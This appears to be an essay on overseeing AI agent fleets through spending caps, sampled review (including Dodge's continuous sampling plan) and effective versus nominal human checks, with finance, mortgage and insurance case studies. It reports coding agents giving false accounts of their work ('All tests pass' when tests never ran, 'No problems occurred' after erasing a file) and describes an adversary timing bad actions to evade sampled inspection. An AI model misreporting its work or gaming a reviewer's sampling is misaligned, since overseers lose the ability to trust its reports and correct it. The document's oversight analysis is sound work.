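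An agent that hands work to sub-agents could also multiply its budget. Ye and Tan require the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the main agent's. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, enforces this by subtracting each sub-agent's allowance from the main agent's. A cap works only if the software counts correctly, and an earlier version of *Concordat* had two faults. It accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 units could have given a sub-agent minus 50 and ended up with 150. It also let agents continue after they had used up their dollar budget. The developers have fixed both.

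### Caps in current products

Ye and Tan compared eight common toolkits for building agents and found that all of them could limit the number of rounds and the running time, but none had a built-in cost budget. A limit on rounds may be a poor substitute. In Khan's tests, such limits led to overshoots of up to 1,395% of the intended cap, because the cost of a round varies so much.

Cloud companies have since added spending caps. Google Cloud has a preview feature that halts a project's use of a service when spending reaches the budget, and the company describes the enforcement as "near real-time". According to Torii, a company that sells software-management tools, Anthropic and Amazon cap spending on a single agent run, while OpenAI and Google cap spending over a billing period. A cap on each run stops a loop early but doesn't limit the number of runs. A monthly cap limits spending across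 all runs, but a loop on the first of the month could use up the budget for other work.

Payment systems can also enforce a spending cap outside the agent. Khan describes a payment provider, ATXP, that rejects requests once the agent's wallet is empty, so the most the agent can lose is what its owner put in. A payment mandate caps only the purchases it covers, so a user who signs ten mandates for $200 each has authorised up to $2,000.

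Ye and Tan used 70 programming problems to measure the effect of limits. One agent wrote code and another reviewed it, either with a budget of 50,000 tokens and three rounds or with no budget and up to six rounds. With the budget, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in problems solved was not statistically significant, but with so few problems in the test, the limits may well have prevented some solutions. The average run used only 7% of its token budget, so most of the reduction probably came from the limit on rounds and from telling the agents how much they had left.

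Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public reports about agent software between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss among them was about $2,150. In another case, a loop cost a Claude Code user $235 in four days. Nobody knows how common overspending is, and Khan's collection can't show it, because he searched for failures and the collection leaves out anything companies kept private. Ye and Tan repeat a second-hand story of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

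Improvado, a marketing-analytics company, says its agents ran up a bill even though their instructions told them not to. The company had no per-task cap and no alerts, and relied on the monthly bill to spot problems. It concludes that software has to enforce such limits.

Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) reports that Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months. An annual budget in a spreadsheet doesn't stop spending. If Uber had capped each month's spending at a twelfth of that budget, and spending had been even, it would have reached the first cap after about ten days. Fortune also repeats a consultant's claim that an unnamed client without usage caps spent half a billion dollars in a month.

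### Trading without approval of each order

Stockbrokers gave up human approval of each order long before AI agents existed, and regulators have since written detailed rules about what should replace it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) explains that brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. Each customer must have a limit, and so must the broker as a whole, like the individual and shared caps for the refund agents. Brokers also need controls against duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size.

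The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure at a broker that lacked adequate limits. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in the software had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. In July 2012 a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers, which left the old function in place there. On 1 August, new orders activated it, and the server kept trading because the function could no longer detect that the orders were complete.

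Each customer's order was in effect a budget of shares, but the server had stopped counting shares against it. In 45 minutes, the server turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to sell. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no software stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Had trading stopped there, a loss in the same proportion to the positions would have been about $140,000, plus any loss from orders already sent. The SEC also found that position limits elsewhere in the firm did not count outstanding orders, the same gap that let Khan's three agents overspend.

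Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account combined positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing ones came from. While the system was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began making the same mistake. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The time in the exposure formula therefore has to run until somebody stops the system, which may be long after somebody first looks at it.

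The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. According to the regulation, this "kill functionality" works only if the firm always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Improvado would have had trouble with this because 161 of its scripts shared one access key, and revoking the key to stop one script would have cut off the others.

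A kill function can't reverse completed trades, just as switching off the refund agents wouldn't bring back money they had already paid out. The European Commission therefore requires several kinds of control, including checks before an order goes out, real-time alerts and checks after the trade.

The regulators' cases are mainly useful as evidence of how these limits fail. They can't show how many accidents the limits have prevented, because regulators rarely investigate an order that the software blocked.

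### Caps that never bind

An automatically enforced cap makes no difference if it is set too high. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock, more than 60 times the roughly 79,000 shares that traded each day across the whole market. Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two companies' share prices briefly fell by 99%. It had set some limits as high as 25 million shares, which it cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

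Low caps interrupt legitimate work, so people are tempted to set high ones. For the refund agents, a manager could use past daily totals to set a cap slightly above the busiest ordinary day. She would still have to revise it as the business changed. A product recall might bring in thousands of valid claims and exhaust the budget by ten in the morning, but a person should be deciding what to do on a day like that.

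### Caps renewed by reflex

A cap that stops the work also fails if the person in charge simply raises it. In October 2012 a rogue trader at Rochdale Securities, a small broker, ordered about $525 million of Apple stock through Morgan Stanley. Rochdale had a daily limit of $200 million, but according to the SEC, Morgan Stanley's trading desk raised it to $500 million and later that day to $750 million so that the orders could go through. The desk could have asked at either increase why a small customer suddenly needed so much. Even if it had refused the first increase, the trader could still have bought $200 million of stock without authority, because the limit applied only to the amount.

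This weakness has appeared elsewhere. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that change limits during the day without requiring approval or recording a reason, and firms that fail to return temporary limits to their old values. Software could restore the old values automatically, so that a manager who raised the refund cap for a recall would not leave it high for the rest of the year.

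Renewing a budget is also a form of approval, with the same risk of fatigue. The number of requests is roughly the total spending divided by the cap. If the fleet normally pays $4,000 a day in refunds and has to ask after every $500, a manager gets eight requests a day. With typical refunds of $50, each request covers ten refunds, and she could check them all in a few minutes. If the fleet had to ask after every $50, she would get 80 requests a day and approve refunds almost one by one. Eight careful reviews seem better than 80 quick ones, but only if each request lists the refunds, because a bare "Budget reached. Continue?" gives her no reason to refuse.

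### Harms that don't reach the cap

A budget limits the loss in each period, but losses can add up across periods. An agent that pays $400 a day in wrong refunds never reaches a $500 daily cap, but it costs the company $100,000 over 250 working days. A monthly cap would limit the damage only if it were much lower than the daily caps added together. Otherwise, somebody has to check individual refunds. An agent whose budget resets at midnight could also pay $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Applying the cap to the previous 24 hours instead would prevent this.

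An agent can also run up costs that its budget doesn't track. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, describes an agent that ran up a bill for Amazon cloud servers it had set up itself. A cap on model use would not have counted the servers. A broader spending cap could cover both, if the company running the agent could combine the two bills quickly enough.

Some harms can't be measured in any unit. If an agent may send ten files a day outside the company, the customer list and a lunch menu each count as one file. Ranking files by sensitivity would help, but someone would then have to judge each file, which is the kind of judgement the budget was meant to avoid.

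*Teaming Up with AI* points out that plain usage limits waste money when they stop an agent before it finishes its work. The loss is minor for a half-written summary, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new. Ye and Tan suggest a warning at 80% of the budget and a reserve of 10 to 15% for unexpected costs. If a task shouldn't be left half done, the software would do better to reserve its whole cost before the agent starts.

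### What the principal has agreed to

The manager who sets a cap authorises a level of risk, not the individual acts. She has accepted that the fleet may pay out up to $5,500 a day. If an agent refunds a customer who never asked for a refund, the payment is still unauthorised, even though it is within budget.

Budgets mainly limit how often an agent can repeat an error. A working cap at Knight would not have prevented the first wrong trade, but it could have prevented nearly all the others. A cap above zero offers no protection against a mistake that does all its harm at once, such as leaking a password.

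A budget can reveal a misreading if the misreading changes the size of the task. If the user who meant to delete 25 emails had set a cap of 100 deletions a day, the agent would have had to ask before deleting any of the 675, provided that the software counted emails and not commands. A cap doesn't help when both readings lead to tasks of about the same size. For example, a user might have four old branches on her own machine while her team has four more on the server. Even with a limit of five deletions, the agent could delete the wrong four.

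## Reviewing a sample

An agent that deletes the wrong four branches stays within a limit of five, so nobody is prompted to check what it did. Sampled review can include such cases because a person examines a chosen fraction of all the agent's actions, whether or not a rule or a budget has stopped them. At 33.2 seconds each, one person could review 300 of the example fleet's 8,000 daily actions (3.75%) in less than three hours. If she spent her whole working day on them, she would have more than a minute and a half for each.

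### Choosing what to review

In simple random sampling, every action has the same chance of review. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) lists three unbiased ways for a factory inspector to draw such a sample. She can pick each item with a fixed probability, take every nth item, or take one at random from each group of n. Taking every nth item is simple but works badly for agents. If an agent repeats a 25-step job and the reviewer checks every 25th action, she will see the same step every time.

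A random sample can also miss small groups of actions. Suppose the fleet's 8,000 daily actions include 20 deletions and 380 messages to outsiders, and the rest are edits and test runs. On nearly half of days, a random sample of 300 would contain no deletions. Stratified sampling avoids this by taking a set number from each group.

Risk-weighted sampling gives more dangerous actions a higher chance of review. The reviewer might examine every deletion, about a fifth of the messages and one edit in 38. Industrial quality control follows a similar principle. According to a NIST handbook, inspectors should look more closely at the most important characteristics, and less closely when past inspections have gone well.

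Unequal sampling makes the results harder to interpret, because each reviewed action stands for a different number of unreviewed ones.

| Kind of action | Taken | Reviewed | Bad ones found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Messages to outsiders | 380 | 80 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Edits and test runs | 7,600 | 200 | 1 | 38 |

The estimate is about 49 bad actions a day. A manager who forgot the weights would see four bad actions in 300 and conclude that there were 107. But most of the 49 comes from a single bad edit, so the estimate is very uncertain.

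Every kind of action needs some chance of review, however safe it looks. At Anthropic, automated systems choose the 50 or so serious cases that people see each week. People can't tell from those cases how much the systems miss, because none come from the actions the systems cleared.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of all actions is bad, the chance that a random sample of n actions contains at least one of them is

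1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, or eight a day. A daily sample of 300 then has a 26% chance of including at least one bad action. After ten working days, the chance that the reviewer has seen at least one reaches 95%, but by then the fleet has taken about 80 bad actions, of which the reviewer has probably seen about three.

The same formula shows how little a clean sample proves. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 actions, the highest rate of bad actions consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. For a sample of n actions, this rate is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 actions it is 1%, which still allows 80 bad actions a day.

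That calculation assumes the reviewer recognises every bad action. If she recognises only a fraction d of the bad actions she reviews (her catch rate), the limit rises to about 3/(n × d), and her chance of catching any particular bad action is d times the share of actions sampled. The table uses the catch rates from the experiments with linked evidence (75.8%) and planted commands (13.6%).

| Catch rate | Highest rate consistent with a clean sample | Bad actions a day at that rate | Chance of catching a particular bad action |
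|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 80 | 3.75% |
| 75.8% | 1.3% | 106 | 2.8% |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | 588 | 0.5% |

Both catch rates come from people answering approval prompts. A reviewer with more time and no agent waiting for her might do better, but she would also raise false alarms. The volunteers who saw linked evidence refused 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, she would flag about 42 harmless actions in a sample of 300, and somebody would have to check those again before deciding whether the sample was clean.

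The formulas also treat the actions as independent, but one agent's actions tend to resemble each other. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied thousands of coding sessions and found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between sessions in the same software project. They were measuring how agents planned and reported their work, so bad actions may cluster more or less than this. If the 300 actions came from 50 agents, six from each, and the correlation within each agent's six was 0.1, the sample would be worth only

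300 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 200

independent actions. A clean result would then allow 120 bad actions a day, even with a perfect reviewer.

Sampling is therefore a way to measure how well a fleet works. It rarely stops a particular act.

### Dodge's plan

Factories faced the problem of checking more items than inspectors could handle long before software did. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to decide from a sample whether a buyer should accept a whole batch of goods. A production line that never stops has no natural batches, and neither does a fleet of agents. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for continuous production, which works as follows:

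1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items. As soon as one is defective, go back to step 1.

The aim, according to Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, is to keep the percentage of defective items in the accepted product below a chosen low figure. In the long run, the inspector examines a share F of the items:

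F = f ÷ [f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ]

If inspectors replace every defective item they find with a good one, the remaining share of defective items is p × (1 − F). The next table applies the plan to the example fleet, with a sampling rate of 3.75%, a requirement of 100 good actions in a row, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

| Share of actions that are bad | Bad actions a day | Reviews a day | Bad actions that get through |
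|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 330 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 80 | 770 | 72 |
| 2.7% | 216 | 3,005 | 135 |
| 5% | 400 | 6,945 | 53 |

The plan has little effect when the agents work well, but it limits the damage when they don't. The number of bad actions that get through peaks at about 135 a day, when 2.7% of actions are bad. Above that rate, the reviewer spends so much time on full inspection that fewer bad actions get through.

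To follow the plan, a company needs enough staff for full inspection, or it has to slow its agents down during it. With one reviewer, only about five of the 50 agents could keep working at full speed until she had seen 100 good actions in a row. If one action in 1,000 were bad, each full inspection would take about an hour and one would occur roughly every three working days, which seems tolerable. If 5% were bad, most of the fleet would be idle most of the time, which is arguably appropriate at that error rate.

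The ceiling depends heavily on how many bad actions the reviewer catches. If she misses one, it counts towards the 100 good ones and full inspection ends too soon. When 5% of actions are bad and she catches 75.8% of those she sees, about 200 of the day's 400 bad actions get through instead of 53. If she catches only 13.6%, about 396 get through. *Development, evaluation, and selection of a dodge continuous sampling plan* addresses a related problem in industrial statistics by adapting the plan to an imperfect correction process.

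Dodge also assumed that the process was "in control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as each item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. A fleet that runs on a single model can easily violate both conditions, since one faulty update can make all 50 agents worse at once. At a sampling rate of 3.75%, about 27 bad actions occur on average after such an update by the time one appears in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the bad actions she sees, the average rises to about 196 by the time she notices one.

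Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit when the process is out of control, but a higher one. In the worst case, an omniscient "evil demon", as Hryniewicz describes it, tries to outsmart the inspector. It produces only bad items during sampling until the inspector finds one, then 100 good items to end the full inspection. About 26 bad items get through in each cycle of about 127 items, or 20%. The limit for the fleet would then be about 1,600 bad actions a day instead of 135.

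Hryniewicz notes that critics consider the demon unrealistic. Most agents probably don't try to outsmart a reviewer, but a company can easily guard against any that do by hiding from them which actions she will review and whether full inspection is in force.

### Before or after the action

A sampled action can either wait for the reviewer's approval or go ahead and be reviewed later. The wait is short when the sample is small. With 300 requests spread over a day, the queueing model used earlier gives an average delay of 51 seconds. But approving actions in advance requires someone to be on duty whenever the agents are working, and the reviewer has to predict what each action will do.

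If a person reviews actions afterwards, no agent has to wait for approval. The reviewer can work through the actions in one sitting, take breaks, and look at actual results. But finding a bad action at that point helps only if someone can still undo it or prevent the next one.

Undoing an agent's work is often hard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classified reports of file damage and leaks by whether the user could recover. Where this was clear, some or all of the loss was permanent in 40% of reports, recovery took substantial effort in 29%, and it was easy in 31%. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they easily restored, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Among reports where it was known whether and when users noticed the harm, they noticed it only later in 10% and were still unaware of it in 8%.

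The same paper's staging file system, which holds changes until the user has reviewed them, makes more of an agent's work reversible. The agent can't commit the changes itself. By default the system also takes a snapshot after every command, so the agent can undo a mistake by returning to an earlier snapshot. This also removes any good changes made since that snapshot, but the system keeps the abandoned versions in case someone needs them.

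Staging would let a company treat a day's changes as a batch, as Dodge and Romig did with goods. A reviewer could examine a sample, then commit the batch or hold it back. Colleagues would have to wait for her decision before they could use the agents' work. If the sample was clean, committing the batch would also put into effect any bad changes outside the sample.

Staging doesn't cover emails and payments, but software could hold them in an outbox for an hour, giving a reviewer time to check a sample and cancel any she rejects. Once they are sent, the company can only apologise or ask for the money back.

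### Who writes the record

Reviewing actions afterwards requires a record of them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, adds an entry to the file system's record for every change. A project's ordinary version history is less secure because it sits in a folder that the agent can delete or overwrite.

Many users read the agent's own summary instead, which may leave out the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account.

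Those reports all concern failures or demonstrated attacks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also studied ordinary work, in a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared each agent's final report with the surrounding software's log of its actions. The logs contained 355,942 actions in total.

On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. To see how much a reader could infer, the researchers gave each report to a language model and asked it which types of action the agent had taken. The model's lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

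A short report was also a weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

When agents followed their original plans closely, their reports matched the log well, but the further they strayed, the more the order of events in the reports resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). A user who approved the plan and later reads the report may therefore find that the two match, even though the agent did something else. The measure is coarse, because it compares only the types of action and most reports contain few claims. It also doesn't show that the reports were wrong about the results.

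Some reports did make claims that the log didn't support.

| Claim in the report | What the log showed |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent searched the test files but never ran the tests |
| "Created PR #117." | The agent looked at test results and settings but never created a pull request |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | The agent edited files and checked their status but never pushed them |

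The study gives no reliable figure for how common such claims are. The researchers had a model check claims against the log, but it agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a sample of 99. Its errors usually favoured the agent, which would, if anything, make the reports look more complete than they were. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts on whether claims were true. More than four-fifths of the sessions used Claude Code, so agents that do other kinds of work may report differently.

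The company should therefore draw its sample from the log. If a reviewer samples from the agents' reports, 10 of every 11 actions can never be selected.

### Choices the user never saw

A reviewer may read a complete log and still miss a choice the user would have wanted to make. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to build a test that scores answers as correct only if they match exactly. The agent writes a test that also accepts answers with a similar meaning. Every command looks normal and the code runs, but the scores no longer measure only exact matches.

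*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models find such choices. One part of the benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to an agent's decision. Each model read the session up to that objection and had to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. The models were told that every session contained such a decision.

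The eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. When a program first sorted the log into requests, actions and responses, the range rose to 37% to 61%. Long sessions were harder. Three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the unsorted logs and 42% on the longest third.

In practice a reviewer doesn't know which sessions contain such a decision. The researchers therefore gave three models 50 sessions that did and 50 that did not, with these results for the sorted logs:

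| Model | Sessions with such a decision that it flagged | Other sessions that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged almost everything, so its high score is not much use. GLM-5.3 could help a company choose what to review. Suppose the fleet completes 200 sessions a day and ten contain a decision the user should have seen. GLM-5.3 would flag about five of those ten and 30 other sessions. A random sample of the same size would contain only about two of the ten. But a company that reviewed only the flagged sessions would never see the other five, so it should also sample some that the model did not flag.

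These scores may understate what models can do, since all eight ran with reasoning off or set low. But the benchmark includes only decisions that users eventually noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder to find. Sun and colleagues did not test human reviewers on it.

They also built the sorting program into Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on real failures. In one, the agent's checks of an outside service passed because the software reused old responses instead of contacting the service. Codex did not mention the central problem in any of the five tasks when it worked normally, but reported it in all five with the added review. They ran each version only once per task, so the results show that the approach can work but not how reliably.

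Hidden choices also affect how a company should sample. To judge the request to send report.csv in the invoice example, a reviewer would need to see the earlier steps, and perhaps the whole session. But reviewing 300 actions as whole sessions would cover only about five typical sessions, and finding no bad choices in five sessions is consistent with up to 45% of all sessions containing one. A compromise is to sample single actions and show each one with the user's instruction and the steps that led to it.

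### The actions nobody reviews

Critics can object that sampling is unfair to the people whom an unsampled action harms. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer's refund, there is about one chance in 27 that anyone will review the decision. The company may know its overall error rate, but that doesn't help the customer. Even careless case-by-case approval would protect her better. At the rate measured with planted commands, it would catch 13.6% of bad actions, while careful review of the sample would catch 2.8%.

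A right to ask for a human review would solve part of this problem, because customers would pick out the cases that matter to them. The right works only if they know something has happened. A customer notices a refused refund, but she may never learn that an agent sent her address to the wrong company.

Sampling is also likely to miss rare, severe harms. Suppose that once a year an agent in the fleet deletes a database that nobody can restore. The company would wait 27 years on average for one of those deletions to appear in its sample. Even then, finding it would not help unless the reviewer saw the action before the agent carried it out.

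Defenders of sampling can reply that a company should review every severe action beforehand and sample only the rest. This may be practical. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched their logs for commands that are hard to reverse, such as forced pushes and the deletion of whole folders, and found that these commands made up 0.3% of all actions. At that rate, the example fleet would take about 26 such actions a day. A reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in a little over two hours.

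The reply is good, but it depends on recognising severe actions in advance. A search for known commands would flag the harmless deletion of a folder of temporary files, but miss a script that deletes the same database in a different way or an email that contains the customer list. Rules and classifiers can make the same mistakes.

Sampling the rest checks the sorting. If the reviewer examines 274 of the remaining actions and finds no severe ones, there could still be as many as 87 severe actions among all the remaining ones that day. After 20 days with none found, the limit falls to about four a day, provided the agents and their work haven't changed. When the company switches to a new model, the old samples are weak evidence about it, so it would be sensible to inspect every action at first and then sample, as in Dodge's plan.

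### What the principal learns

Sampled review doesn't authorise anything in advance. About 7,700 of the fleet's daily actions go unreviewed, so their authority has to come from a delegation, a policy or the user's original instruction. A principal who reviews a sampled change and keeps it has at most ratified that one change.

Sampling catches errors that happen often but will probably miss a mistake that happens once. If an agent makes the same mistake 80 times a day, a sample of 300 will almost certainly include it, and the principal can correct the cause before the next day's work.

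A sample can also show the principal how her agents interpret instructions, as long as it includes the instruction with each action. If "clean up old branches" appears next to the command that deleted the team's branches, she can clarify that she meant only the local ones. The correction will apply to later requests, but she can recover the deleted branches only if somebody kept a copy.

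## Telling a real human check from a nominal one

A human check is nominal if it is formally in place but has almost no chance of changing the outcome. Suppose a company has a person review 300 of its agents' 8,000 daily actions. If the reviewer approves all 300 without reading them, the check is nominal, though the company could still say that a person checks its agents' work. Companies relied on nominal checks long before AI agents existed, and two American cases are unusually well documented.

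### Signing 400 documents a day

Around 2010, mortgage lenders in 23 US states and other jurisdictions had to go to court before foreclosing on a home. An employee typically swore in an affidavit that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower had fallen behind. Judges routinely decided these cases on the documents alone, so they relied on the employee to have checked the facts.

Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for the lender GMAC. In *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he received about 400 documents a day. He compared the sums owed with the figures in the company's computer system, but he didn't read every paragraph or check that the supporting papers were attached. He estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on each affidavit requesting a judgment. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, so he can't have spent that long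 on most of them.

Stephan relied on outside lawyers to get the documents right. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* describes similar testimony from other companies. A signer at OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and trusted a contractor to have checked it. A signer at Chase said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

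The best evidence of how managers kept this practice going comes from Wells Fargo. The HUD Office of Inspector General, which audits the US housing department's programmes, reports in its *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) that some employees signed up to 600 documents a day. Several held the title "vice president of loan documentation", which gave them no authority except to sign. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

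Signers told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload. In March 2008 management cut the time allowed from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Documents now arrived by nine in the morning for signature by noon, and an email encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes a day for them. Signers often signed more than 100 affidavits in a morning, so half an hour would have allowed less than 18 seconds for each.

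One manager tried to prove that her department needed more staff. She and her team began a two-week trial in which they read and verified every affidavit before signing it. A backlog built up within days, and senior managers ordered her to go back to signing without reading.

The inspector general examined only 14 completed Wells Fargo foreclosures in detail, but employees had signed the affidavits in all 14 without verifying them. The bank's managers and lawyers also sat in on some of the interviews, which may have made employees less candid.

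In February 2012, Wells Fargo, Ally (GMAC's parent company) and three other companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, according to HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012). The settlement also covered other abuses, such as deceptive offers to modify loans. The banks maintained that nobody had wrongly lost a home. Most borrowers probably had missed payments, but the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) reports that two of the five companies had claimed debts that were unsupported or miscalculated.

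### A denial every 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a program called PxDx to check whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of conditions for which Cigna would cover the treatment. If it wasn't, the program marked the claim for denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches.

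Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Cigna sent each doctor a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

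One rejected claim was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

Before its doctors began signing these rejections, Cigna had paid many small claims without looking at them, because a review cost more than the claim. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and expected to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it would otherwise have paid. The nominal check therefore not only failed to prevent wrong decisions, but was also cheap enough to make it profitable to reject claims that Cigna would once have paid. Cheap approval of agents' actions could similarly encourage a company to give its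 agents work that it would not otherwise have delegated.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures, and The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* said the story was "riddled with factual errors". PxDx may well have sped up payment of the claims it approved, but that doesn't explain how a doctor could examine a rejected claim in 1.2 seconds.

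The chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna after the report. According to ProPublica, she noted that about 80% of the company's denials in another part of its business were overturned, and suggested that PxDx might be making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. Patients also sued. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case continue, in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Such a ruling doesn't decide whether the allegations are true, as Courthouse News explains. The judge also removed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their insurance claims. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August shows that the two sides were still gathering evidence three years after the suit began.

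### Four conditions for effective oversight

The signers and the doctors failed as reviewers for several different reasons. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that help to separate them. A person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has all four:

- causal power, which means she can change what the system does or what results from it
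- epistemic access, which means she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to avert it
- self-control, which means she can decide on any available course and carry it out
- fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk

The Cigna doctors mainly lacked epistemic access, because the facts that could have shown a denial to be wrong were in files they didn't open. The Wells Fargo manager found a way to get the facts, but she had no power to keep using it. Sterz and colleagues include the ability to stay attentive in self-control, so a person signing her six-hundredth document of the day may lack self-control. The scorecards put pressure on intentions by rewarding speed.

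Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, like a stop button that doesn't work. Refusing an agent's command is a pseudo-option if the agent then does the same thing through a script that needs no approval. Claude's "Needs approval" setting for email drafts was also a pseudo-option in Michael and Roesner's tests.

They also describe role conflicts, such as a recruiter who must find the best candidates and also check that the software ranking them is fair. A developer who approves her own agent's actions has a similar conflict, because she wants the work finished and each refusal delays it. Even if she is honest, she has a reason to hope that the next command is fine. A colleague wouldn't have the same incentive, though he would know less about what she had asked for.

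The conditions may seem too vague to apply, since a reviewer must know "enough" and have "sufficient" power. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate because a factory robot and a university admissions system need different kinds of oversight. That is reasonable, but it lets a company convince itself that any reviewer meets the conditions. Sterz and colleagues also accept that a reviewer may know enough without knowing everything, provided she can achieve the aims of the oversight. So the only way to find out whether she knows enough may be to see how well she achieves those aims.

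### What the law counts as a review

Some laws apply only if no human takes part in a decision. Sterz and colleagues cite Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits decisions made solely by automated means. If any signature counted as human involvement, a company could avoid that limit by employing someone to sign.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, requiring providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues interpret this as requiring a minimum level of effectiveness. Under their reading, an ineffective human check would not satisfy it. They consider their own four conditions more practical than the Act's provisions. Most coding sessions would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants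 could.

American insurance regulators have looked more closely at what the reviewer does. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim, and its former insurance commissioner told ProPublica that a review lasting seconds could hardly qualify. Maryland's regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with state law.

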